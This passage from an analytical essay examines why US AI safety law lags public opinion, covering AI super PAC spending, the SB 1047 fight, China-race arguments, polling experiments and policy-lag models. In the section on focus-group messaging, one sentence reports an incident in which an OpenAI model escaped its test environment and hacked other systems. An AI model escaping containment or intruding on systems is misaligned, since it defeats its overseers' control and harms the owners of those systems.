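A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Amodei also gave $1 million to the super PAC network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its own gift could not be spent on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and ask other donors to fund election spending.

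The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future's cofounder, Josh Vlasto, said the group would back candidates who favor a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The networks mainly disagree about how strong those guardrails should be and whether states can add to them.

Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. By late June 2026, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to figures Rogelberg cites. This is very different from Olson's picture, in which only one side can afford to fight. Because both sides spend, the total amount of AI money in an election is a poor measure of the pressure on legislators to oppose regulation.

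Some of the ads hardly concerned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 before a Texas primary on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. Such a win may give the industry an ally in Congress, but it doesn't mean that voters agreed with the industry.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

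The most expensive contest over AI was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, won about 35% of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won about 39%.

Reports put AI spending on the race at $21 million to $27 million. They agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but they count the money on his side differently. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million for Public First, which fits Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Stan gives about $15 million, possibly because of later filings. Rogelberg's total of $27 million includes $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs, some of them outside Public First. None of these totals includes the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg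 spent to help Lasher.

Bores therefore had about twice as much AI money on his side as against him, so it is hard to call his loss a simple victory for the industry. Lasher had other advantages, including the support of Governor Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the seat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. The attacks probably did make Bores better known, but polls often change a lot as a primary approaches, and he also had millions of dollars of favorable advertising.

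Leading the Future gained little in policy from his defeat. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told both AI camps that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

### The November 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $170 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Some accounts combine the two into about $250 million, which makes AI money look more important than it was. The largest sum spent on a losing effort in that combined total was $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and all of it came from crypto.

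White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the results race by race. The table below includes only the AI money in competitive races with a result by the next morning:

| Race | AI group | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million for Mike Rogers | No |
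| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | No |
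| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and possibly others | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | No |
| Colorado 8th district | You Can Push Back | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, in the primary | Yes |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Yes |

White describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules. A crypto billionaire funds You Can Push Back, but the group focuses on AI regulation. Other counts of the AI money behind Graham are higher. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports $4.5 million, and Stan reports $4.8 million.

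About $7.6 million of the money in the table went to the losing side and $2.5 million to the winning side. The AI groups may not deserve much of the blame for the losses. All seven losing candidates they backed were Republicans in a strong year for Democrats, and outside South Carolina the amounts were small for such important races. But Graham's opponent attacked her as "Data Center Darline", so the AI industry's support may have hurt her.

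AI groups have also spent too little on general elections to judge how well that spending works. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

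Spending on a safe seat can still make sense if the aim is to win a future committee member's goodwill. It also makes a super PAC look successful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe seats raised the win rate of Fairshake, the main crypto network and the model for AI super PACs. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

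### Deterrence

A super PAC might influence the law even if most of its candidates lose. A state legislator who sees Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, though nobody can measure how often this happens. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an attack if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wants them to expect help.

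The crypto industry offers some evidence that campaign spending can deter lawmakers. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, who lost his Senate seat. In July 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted, with votes from 18 Senate Democrats. Some no doubt liked the bill, but others probably feared similar spending against them. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 despite even more crypto spending should reduce that fear, as White argues.

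For AI, the timing limits how much deterrence by super PACs can explain. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before Leading the Future existed, and Congress failed to pass a frontier safety law in 2023 and 2024, when no AI super PAC was that large.

The evidence since then is mixed. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, soon after Leading the Future announced it would target Bores. But Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, and members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a month after Bores lost. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his election to the state Senate.

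The Illinois law is weaker evidence against deterrence than it appears, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Legislators who fear a super PAC could avoid proposing the measures that companies dislike most and still pass others. No state has enacted the ban on risky releases that was in both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Deterrence may be one reason, but the governors of California and New York had both objected to broad duties on developers, and Newsom had done so before the AI super PACs began.

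## The view that officials were persuaded by other arguments or misread the public

Some officials may have opposed AI rules because they found the opposing arguments convincing, and others because they misjudged what voters wanted. The evidence for the first explanation is better. Members of Congress who fought SB 1047 gave detailed reasons, some good and some based on mistakes about the bill. Politicians and their staff often misread public opinion on other issues, but hardly anyone has tested whether they do so on AI. The arguments officials used have had much less effect on voters.

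### The lead over China

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China in AI was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this as an example of an "arms race" argument that has taken over American AI policy debates since 2022. Swartz writes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that President Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks have also argued that regulation could cost the country its lead. If the country did lose its lead, Americans would still face the dangers of advanced AI, but from systems their government could not regulate.

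The argument depends on how much a particular rule would slow American companies. A long pause by the United States alone could well give China the lead. But publishing a safety framework, as SB 53 requires, takes only some staff time at a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Testing before release falls in between, and a delay of a few weeks matters more if the American lead is small.

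Someone can also accept that the AI race with China matters and still support safety rules, because the United States can protect its lead in other ways. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that the United States should stop China from using American chips, cloud computing and AI models, which would increase the American lead and make it safer to regulate at home.

### Fifty sets of state rules

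In his December 2025 order, Trump warned of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on startups. The worry is reasonable because legal costs don't shrink much with company size. If each state's law took $20,000 of a lawyer's time, complying with all 50 would cost $1 million, which Google would hardly notice but which might put a ten-person company out of business.

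The worry applies much less to frontier AI than to state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can affect small firms. Only three states have frontier laws, their definitions are nearly the same, and most of the duties fall on very large developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, concluded that "universal preemption is likely unnecessary for now". It suggested that Congress begin with national security risks, let states experiment, and reconsider the division of powers later.

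### Liability and open models

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, defended open models in an August 2024 letter to Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Many small companies build products on models that larger companies let anyone download. Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what strangers did with those models. She also thought nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

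Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored the bill, answered these points in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi explained that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would take over responsibility for its safety.

That answers the complaint about off switches for downloaded models, but not the whole liability objection. Someone can remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from the altered version. A company might decide it could never release a very capable model openly on those terms. Supporters of the bill could reply that this was the right result for a model that could help kill many people, since nobody can recall it once strangers have copies. The benefit of preventing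 such a release depends on how likely such a model is, which was the main point in dispute.

### Judgment and obedience

Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his own judgment to follow theirs would be betraying them. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, took a similar position when they asked the speaker of the California Assembly to stop SB 1047. They wrote that they had concluded, largely from talking to their expert staff, that the bill would be "adverse to the national interest" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). There is a good case for officials using their own judgment here, because voters who want AI to be safe may not know whether a particular audit or liability rule would make it safer.

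Gandhi replied that the job of elected officials "rests on respecting what voters want". That is too simple, since it would require them to pass any bad bill with a good poll. Hanna Pitkin gave a better standard in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Representatives may go against their constituents' wishes, but they should not do so persistently without a good reason that appeals to their constituents' interests. By that standard, a governor can veto one bill and publish his reasons. It is harder to justify years without any federal safety law, particularly when many members of Congress have never explained what they would support instead. (Burke gave up his Bristol seat in 1780, when he expected to lose it.)

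### How framing works

Framing changes how much weight people give to each consideration, without necessarily changing what they believe about the facts. In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson and colleagues showed people news reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Viewers were more willing to tolerate the rally when the report framed it as a free speech issue than when it framed it as a public order issue.

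Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe the process with a simple model:

attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad someone thinks a policy is on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight they give i. Suppose a legislator rates a testing law +6 for safety and −4 for innovation. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +2, so the legislator supports the law. If months of meetings about innovation change the weights to 0.35 and 0.65, the total falls to −0.5, and the legislator opposes the law even though their beliefs about its effects haven't changed.

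A false claim about a bill works differently, because it changes v. The campaign against SB 1047 used both.

### The arguments over SB 1047

The most disputed claim was that AI developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The startup investor Y Combinator and others made this claim in June 2024. It had some basis in the text, because early versions of the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Wiener called the claim false, and the August amendments removed the perjury provision anyway.

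Other opponents made the bill seem to be about students, startups and universities, rather than the few giant companies its supporters described. Venture capitalists wrote in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI". After the August amendments, a coalition still argued in a letter published by the technology trade group CCIA (2024) that the bill's effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'".

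Lofgren's August 7 letter also contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Industry groups similarly called the bill's critical harms "theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Asking for evidence is fair, but a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe can't wait for one to happen. Gandhi pointed out that the same legislature could deal with both kinds of harm. The White House gave more weight to the national security risks in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model made some of them concrete.

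Lofgren's letter clearly overstated at least one point when it said the bill required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not exist yet. Gandhi replied that the bill did not require this, and that the institute had published relevant guidance in July.

#### How the letters spread

Industry and Democrats in Congress passed the arguments back and forth. CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) quoted Lofgren two days after the letter to Wiener, alongside the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom to ask for a veto, a step they called "somewhat unusual", GovTech reported. Nancy Pelosi then cited their letter and an article by Li in a statement against the bill. NetChoice also cited the House letter, and the U.S. Chamber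 of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna.

The arguments were probably more persuasive to Newsom because they came from senior members of his own party, whom he could not dismiss as easily as a trade group. An opinion piece in The Guardian argued that the arguments had originated with industry. It noted that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the House letter, that the firm had invested in Li's startup, and that the top three signers had taken over $4 million from the industry during their careers.

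These connections justify suspicion, but they don't show where the arguments came from. Academics and open-source developers had their own reasons to worry about the bill's effect on open models. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and praised its public reporting rules, which would be unlikely if they only wanted to please AI companies.

After the veto, Lofgren said that AI rules belonged at the federal level and that Congress was "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). This argument has held up the worst of all, since more than two years later Congress still had not passed a frontier safety law.

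### The same arguments in the preemption debate

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium objected to a patchwork of state laws and, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (2025), presented fast AI development as critical to competing with China. The institute found that voters still opposed the moratorium by three to one.

Opponents won in the Senate partly by making the vote about children, musicians and states' rights. A Republican senator could believe everything Cruz said about China and still think those issues mattered more. The China argument is evidently powerful in Congress, but not enough to beat well-organized rival arguments. SB 1047's supporters, by contrast, had warned mainly about catastrophes, which officials could more easily dismiss as remote.

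### What happens when voters hear these arguments

The best evidence that the China argument can change minds comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). This conservative project, working with a company founded by the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters in May 2024. It asked them whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit development. It then asked whether rapid AI development at home was a greater risk than China becoming the world leader, and whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to respect an agreement on AI. Finally, it asked the same people the first question again.

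| Group | Prefer limits, before and after | Prefer fast development, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All voters | 66% → 50% | 19% → 33% |
| Republicans | 66% → 50% | 19% → 35% |
| Democrats | 64% → 50% | 24% → 36% |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% → 52% | 14% → 30% |
| Generation Z | 55% → 53% | 34% → 35% |

A 16-point drop is large, though it may overstate the effect. The poll had no control group, respondents heard only one side of the argument, and some probably guessed which answer the pollster wanted. Voters still preferred limits by 17 points. The argument hardly affected the youngest voters, perhaps because they already cared less about winning the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 56% of people aged 65 and over think it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of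 those under 30.

Other surveys included the tradeoff in the question. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose, and Swartz reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested a related argument, that a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons could give enemies who used them an advantage. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% supported it.

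GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 experiment on about 2,000 Americans in which most messages about an arms race with China barely changed people's preferences. The exception was a message about the dangers of such a race, which led to 27% less agreement that the country should invest more in military AI.

Messages about innovation have had mixed results. In May 2024, researchers gave 829 Americans a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 others one about its risks, while a control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but it did not make people think federal regulation was less important. The article on risks raised how important people thought regulation was by 0.21 points. The researchers removed people who rushed through an article, but the control group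 had no article, so the groups may have differed slightly in attentiveness.

Telling people about a more specific benefit of AI can reduce their support for regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages on 2,142 Americans and found that a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation.

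Safety messages can also fail. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and it convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. This version worked much better, perhaps because it described something that had already happened.

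Some of the conservative men in these groups worried that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. But most of them wanted a binding international agreement rather than fewer rules at home. Many participants also didn't believe a script they heard about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy. Focus groups are too small to show how common these views are.

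### Whether officials misread voters

Officials who talk about a race with China are right that voters care about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public's view broadly matched the White House's. In Pew's survey, only 22% thought American leadership was not too important or not important at all. A politician could easily conclude that voters would object to anything that slowed American AI, but it would be a mistake to assume that voters rank the race above safety. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes this as a disconnect between voters and people in power, though the poll behind the article came from a campaign by creative organizations that want AI companies to respect copyright.

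Politicians do make large mistakes about public opinion on other issues. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 state legislators and candidates to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, Republicans by much more. One probable reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones.

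Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found a similar problem among senior congressional staff. About a hundred aides estimated opinion in their district or state on five issues, including gun background checks and limits on carbon dioxide, and their estimates were often far off. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors, and aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Fewer than one in ten of the aides invited took part. The study also couldn't show that contact with business caused the errors, since aides who already agreed with business groups might have chosen to meet them more often.

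Both findings suggest that officials would underestimate support for AI rules. Companies employ most of the lobbyists who work on AI, and Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the staff whose advice they relied on routinely consulted people in industry, academia and government. Officials may also assume that the public shares their views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did. Most members of Congress and their senior aides fit that description. But the same respondents had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules, so officials' social position doesn't explain a general dislike of regulation.

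There seems to be no published survey of how members of Congress estimate their constituents' views on frontier AI. The nearest evidence is about officials' own opinions. In surveys of local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023, a majority supported government oversight of AI, and many felt poorly prepared to make decisions about it. Congressional staff in the April 2026 Punchbowl News poll seem to have judged about right how much voters cared about AI, since few staff expected it to matter much in the midterms and few voters were naming it as an issue.

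Legislators' misperceptions of public opinion may also be hard to correct. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some New Mexico legislators poll results from their districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators became more likely to vote with their constituents. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 legislators a website showing local opinion, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating opinion afterward. In the SB 1047 debate, legislators could also choose between rival polls with opposite results.

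### Who answers public consultations

Governments can ask the public directly, but very few people reply. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared AI consultations in three countries:

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap | AI models with open weights |
| Period | June–August 2023 | January–February 2024 | February–March 2024 |
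| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Residents per submission, roughly | 50,000 | 700,000 | 1 million |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |

All three consultations drew comments from far less than 1% of the population. The US agency published nine main questions with 52 parts, which must have put off many people who only wanted to say that AI worried them. Colombia allowed about a week for replies and published its final roadmap six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft. Australia did more, holding public meetings, publishing a summary of what people had told it and setting up a temporary group of expert advisers. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had really changed policy in response to the comments.

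That may be a harsh verdict on Australia. Officials who ignore comments aren't always ignoring the public, because the people who comment are rarely typical of it. Many of the anonymous Americans who commented strongly favored open-source AI, a subject most voters have probably never considered. An official who took those comments as public opinion would have concluded something quite different from what the polls show.

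After the American consultation, the agency's report advised the government not to restrict open models for the time being. About a week later, Lofgren cited that advice against SB 1047, noting that the agency had sought comment "from the community". The advice may well have been sound, but the comments came from a few hundred people and organizations.

### Conviction or convenience

An official can sincerely believe an argument that came from a lobbyist, so tracing an argument to industry doesn't show whether the official believed it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some people who talk about the race with China are true believers, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. It also quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on how useful the argument is in Washington: "attach the word China to anything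 and you can get it done".

Officials' decisions are more informative when the argument about racing China conflicts with the industry's interests. Someone who puts the lead over China first should want strict controls on exports of advanced chips, even though Nvidia loses sales. The Trump administration instead approved sales of AI chips to China. Its defenders could reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, so the approval doesn't prove insincerity. But it is hard to argue both that requiring a safety report endangers the American lead and that selling China the chips doesn't. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, points out that industry has used the same race argument against antitrust and privacy rules, which suggests that some companies opposed regulation before they adopted the argument.

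The administration forced Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, to withdraw its two best models. Officials who only wanted to please AI companies would not have done this. But Anthropic had supported regulation more openly than its main rivals, so acting against it may have been politically easier.

There is better evidence that Lofgren and Eshoo were sincere. They said they had defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption, even when industry strongly opposed them, and acknowledged that the August amendments had improved SB 1047. But the amendments did not change their conclusion, and their main remaining objections (weak science, harm to open models and the need for federal rules) would have applied to almost any state law that imposed real duties.

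If its sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in 2027, it will be a useful test of whether members of Congress who said they opposed SB 1047 because they wanted national rules meant it. A member who opposes the act because its audits are badly designed may be consistent, but one who argues that Congress should leave the matter to the states would be much harder to believe.

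## The view that policy is late and catching up

The law on AI may be behind public opinion but catching up. Three states enacted frontier AI laws within two years of the SB 1047 veto, and by December 2026 members of Congress had written bills stricter than SB 1047. That is fast for American lawmaking. But on other popular issues the law has moved partway toward public opinion and then stopped, and a delay of a few years may do more damage with AI than with most issues.

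The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that public support often comes years before legislation, citing marijuana legalization, term limits and universal health insurance. Two of these are weak examples, since the United States still has neither term limits for Congress nor universal health insurance. Majorities that eventually got the laws they wanted are easier to remember than those still waiting.

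### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gave the idea of catching up a more exact form. People ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and stop asking once they have enough:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it gets, and R is its demand for more. If the government does more than the public prefers, R becomes negative and people ask for less.

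Nobody can observe P* directly. Wlezien measured R as the percentage of Americans who said the government spent too little on something minus the percentage who said it spent too much. He then checked whether R fell when Congress appropriated more money between 1977 and 1991, using dislike of the Soviet Union to estimate how much defense people wanted. The model worked well for defense. If attitudes to the Soviet Union stayed the same, his estimates imply that R would rise about 11 points in a year when the defense budget only kept up with inflation, and fall about 15 points if the budget grew 10% faster than inflation. People reacted much less to social spending, and hardly at all to spending on foreign aid, space or crime, which they probably followed less closely.

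This shows that opinion reacts to policy, but the delay view also needs policy to react to opinion. A simple version is:

ΔP = kR

where ΔP is the change in policy over a year and k is the share of the gap that the government closes. The best evidence that k is above zero comes from Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, who studied the states from 1936 to 2014. More liberal opinion in a state predicted more liberal policy later, but large changes took many years of small steps.

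Suppose that the public wants 80 units of AI regulation and has 20, and that the government closes a tenth of the gap every year. The result depends on whether the public keeps wanting the same amount:

| Years later | Gap if the public still wants 80 | Gap if the public wants 5 more units every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 35 | 56 |
| 10 | 21 | 53 |
| 20 | 7 | 51 |

In the last column, the gap never falls below 50 because policy and preferences both end up rising by about five units a year. Policy is responsive throughout but never becomes congruent. AI policy could easily follow this pattern if people want stricter rules as models become more capable.

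The Annenberg question on AI regulation has the same form as Wlezien's and gives an R of 57 (65% "too little" minus 8% "too much"). A single poll can't show whether R is falling. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the government was doing too little rose from 69% to 74% during a period when California and New York enacted their frontier laws. Perhaps few people noticed those laws, or perhaps they noticed but by then wanted more regulation. Both explanations fit the model, so it is hard to test the model on AI.

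### Policy windows

The thermostatic model suggests steady adjustment, whereas John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why policy often stands still and then jumps. Kingdon described three separate streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals experts and advocates have ready, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

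Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that, in this model, people look for problems that their existing solutions could address, as well as for solutions to existing problems. Advocates may spend years on a bill with no immediate chance of passing so that it is ready when a crisis comes.

In 2023, Congress was paying attention to AI but had no agreed frontier bill. By September 2026 it was still paying attention and had several bills, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and President Trump still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that an AI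 bill would probably be impossible even in the session between the election and January. He was asking the Senate to approve a narrower bill for a "kill switch" that companies would control.

The election then changed the politics of AI regulation. Sixteen days later, two Democrats and a Republican published the plan described in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

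Kingdon's account fits these events, but it could easily be made to fit almost any others, because a bill's passage can be attributed to an open window and its failure to one that closed too soon. The account is more useful as a list of what to check in advance.

### Marijuana and background checks

Marijuana is the usual example of law following opinion. Gallup polls reproduced in Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025* show that support for legalization rose from 12% in 1969 to 31% in 2000, 48% in 2012 and 70% in 2023, then fell to 64% in 2025. Moritz College of Law's *Drugs on the Ballot* counts 24 states that have legalized recreational use. Fourteen did so by popular vote, which many campaigners chose because legislatures were reluctant.

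Colorado and Washington voted for the first of these laws in November 2012, the year before national support passed 50%, according to Gallup's *Grassroots Support for Legalizing Marijuana Hits Record 70%*. Early state laws may have helped to persuade people elsewhere. Congress still has not followed. In November 2026, 13 years after most Americans came to favor legalization, the campaign group Marijuana Policy Project was still urging Congress to end federal prohibition in *A green wave*.

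Universal background checks would require private gun sales to go through the same checks as sales by licensed dealers. Support has been between 80% and 90% for more than two decades, according to The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence. The best chance for a federal law came after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. Polls found up to 91% support, but in April 2013 a bill to expand checks got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed (ThinkProgress, *Public Support For Background Checks Remains Strong*). In 2022, after another school shooting, Congress passed a narrower law that added checks on buyers under 21 but left many private sales exempt.

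Twenty-four states have legalized marijuana, and Giffords, a gun-control group, counts 22 that require background checks on at least some private gun sales. Congress has done neither. The main difference is that marijuana legalization spread faster, reaching all 24 states in 11 years, whereas California has required checks on private gun sales since the early 1990s.

Opponents of gun laws are well organized, and many of them vote on the issue. In a February 2022 CNN poll, 45% of Republican-leaning voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, compared with 40% of Democratic-leaning voters. Marijuana legalization never faced a comparable bloc of voters. By 2023 it also had majority support in both parties, while votes on gun measures in four states closely followed the presidential vote.

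The majority for background checks may also be smaller than it looks. The Trace reports that support at the ballot box in those four states was 22 to 36 points lower than national polls had implied. Maine voters rejected background checks by 51.8% to 48.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales Initiative (2016)*. A pollster who worked on one of the measures argued in The Hill that ballots turn a simple idea into off-putting legal language, so the results are a poor guide to opinion. The legal wording probably explains part of the difference, but the opposing campaigns must have had some effect too.

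As with marijuana, voters in both parties favor regulating AI, and few people vote against it. AI is more like background checks in having organized opponents, though these are companies rather than voters. Frontier AI laws have also had to go through legislatures, without the ballot measures that did much to legalize marijuana. Caughey and Warshaw found that direct democracy made no clear difference to responsiveness when averaged over hundreds of issues, but it plainly mattered for marijuana.

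### From the veto to the December 2026 bills

The state laws that followed the veto were weaker than SB 1047 but have been getting stronger, most clearly with Illinois's yearly audit. The federal bills of December 2026 go further still. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

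- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft that came out of the November outline, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities.
- A revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards.

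None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of them. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This is a shift toward the majority view, since most voters oppose removing state rules before Congress replaces them.

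However, the stricter bills may partly reflect who wrote them. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. Stricter bills that attract fewer Republicans are not necessarily closer to becoming law.

The White House is better evidence of adaptation, because it spent 2025 fighting state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. This fits Caughey and Warshaw's finding that most responsiveness to public opinion comes from officials already in power. In MIT News' *People power*, Caughey says that incumbents adjust "on the margins" as opinion changes, even when their party keeps control.

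It is harder to show that officials are responding to voters rather than to the technology. Anthropic's Mythos model might have changed minds in the White House even without pressure from voters.

### What the view predicts for 2027

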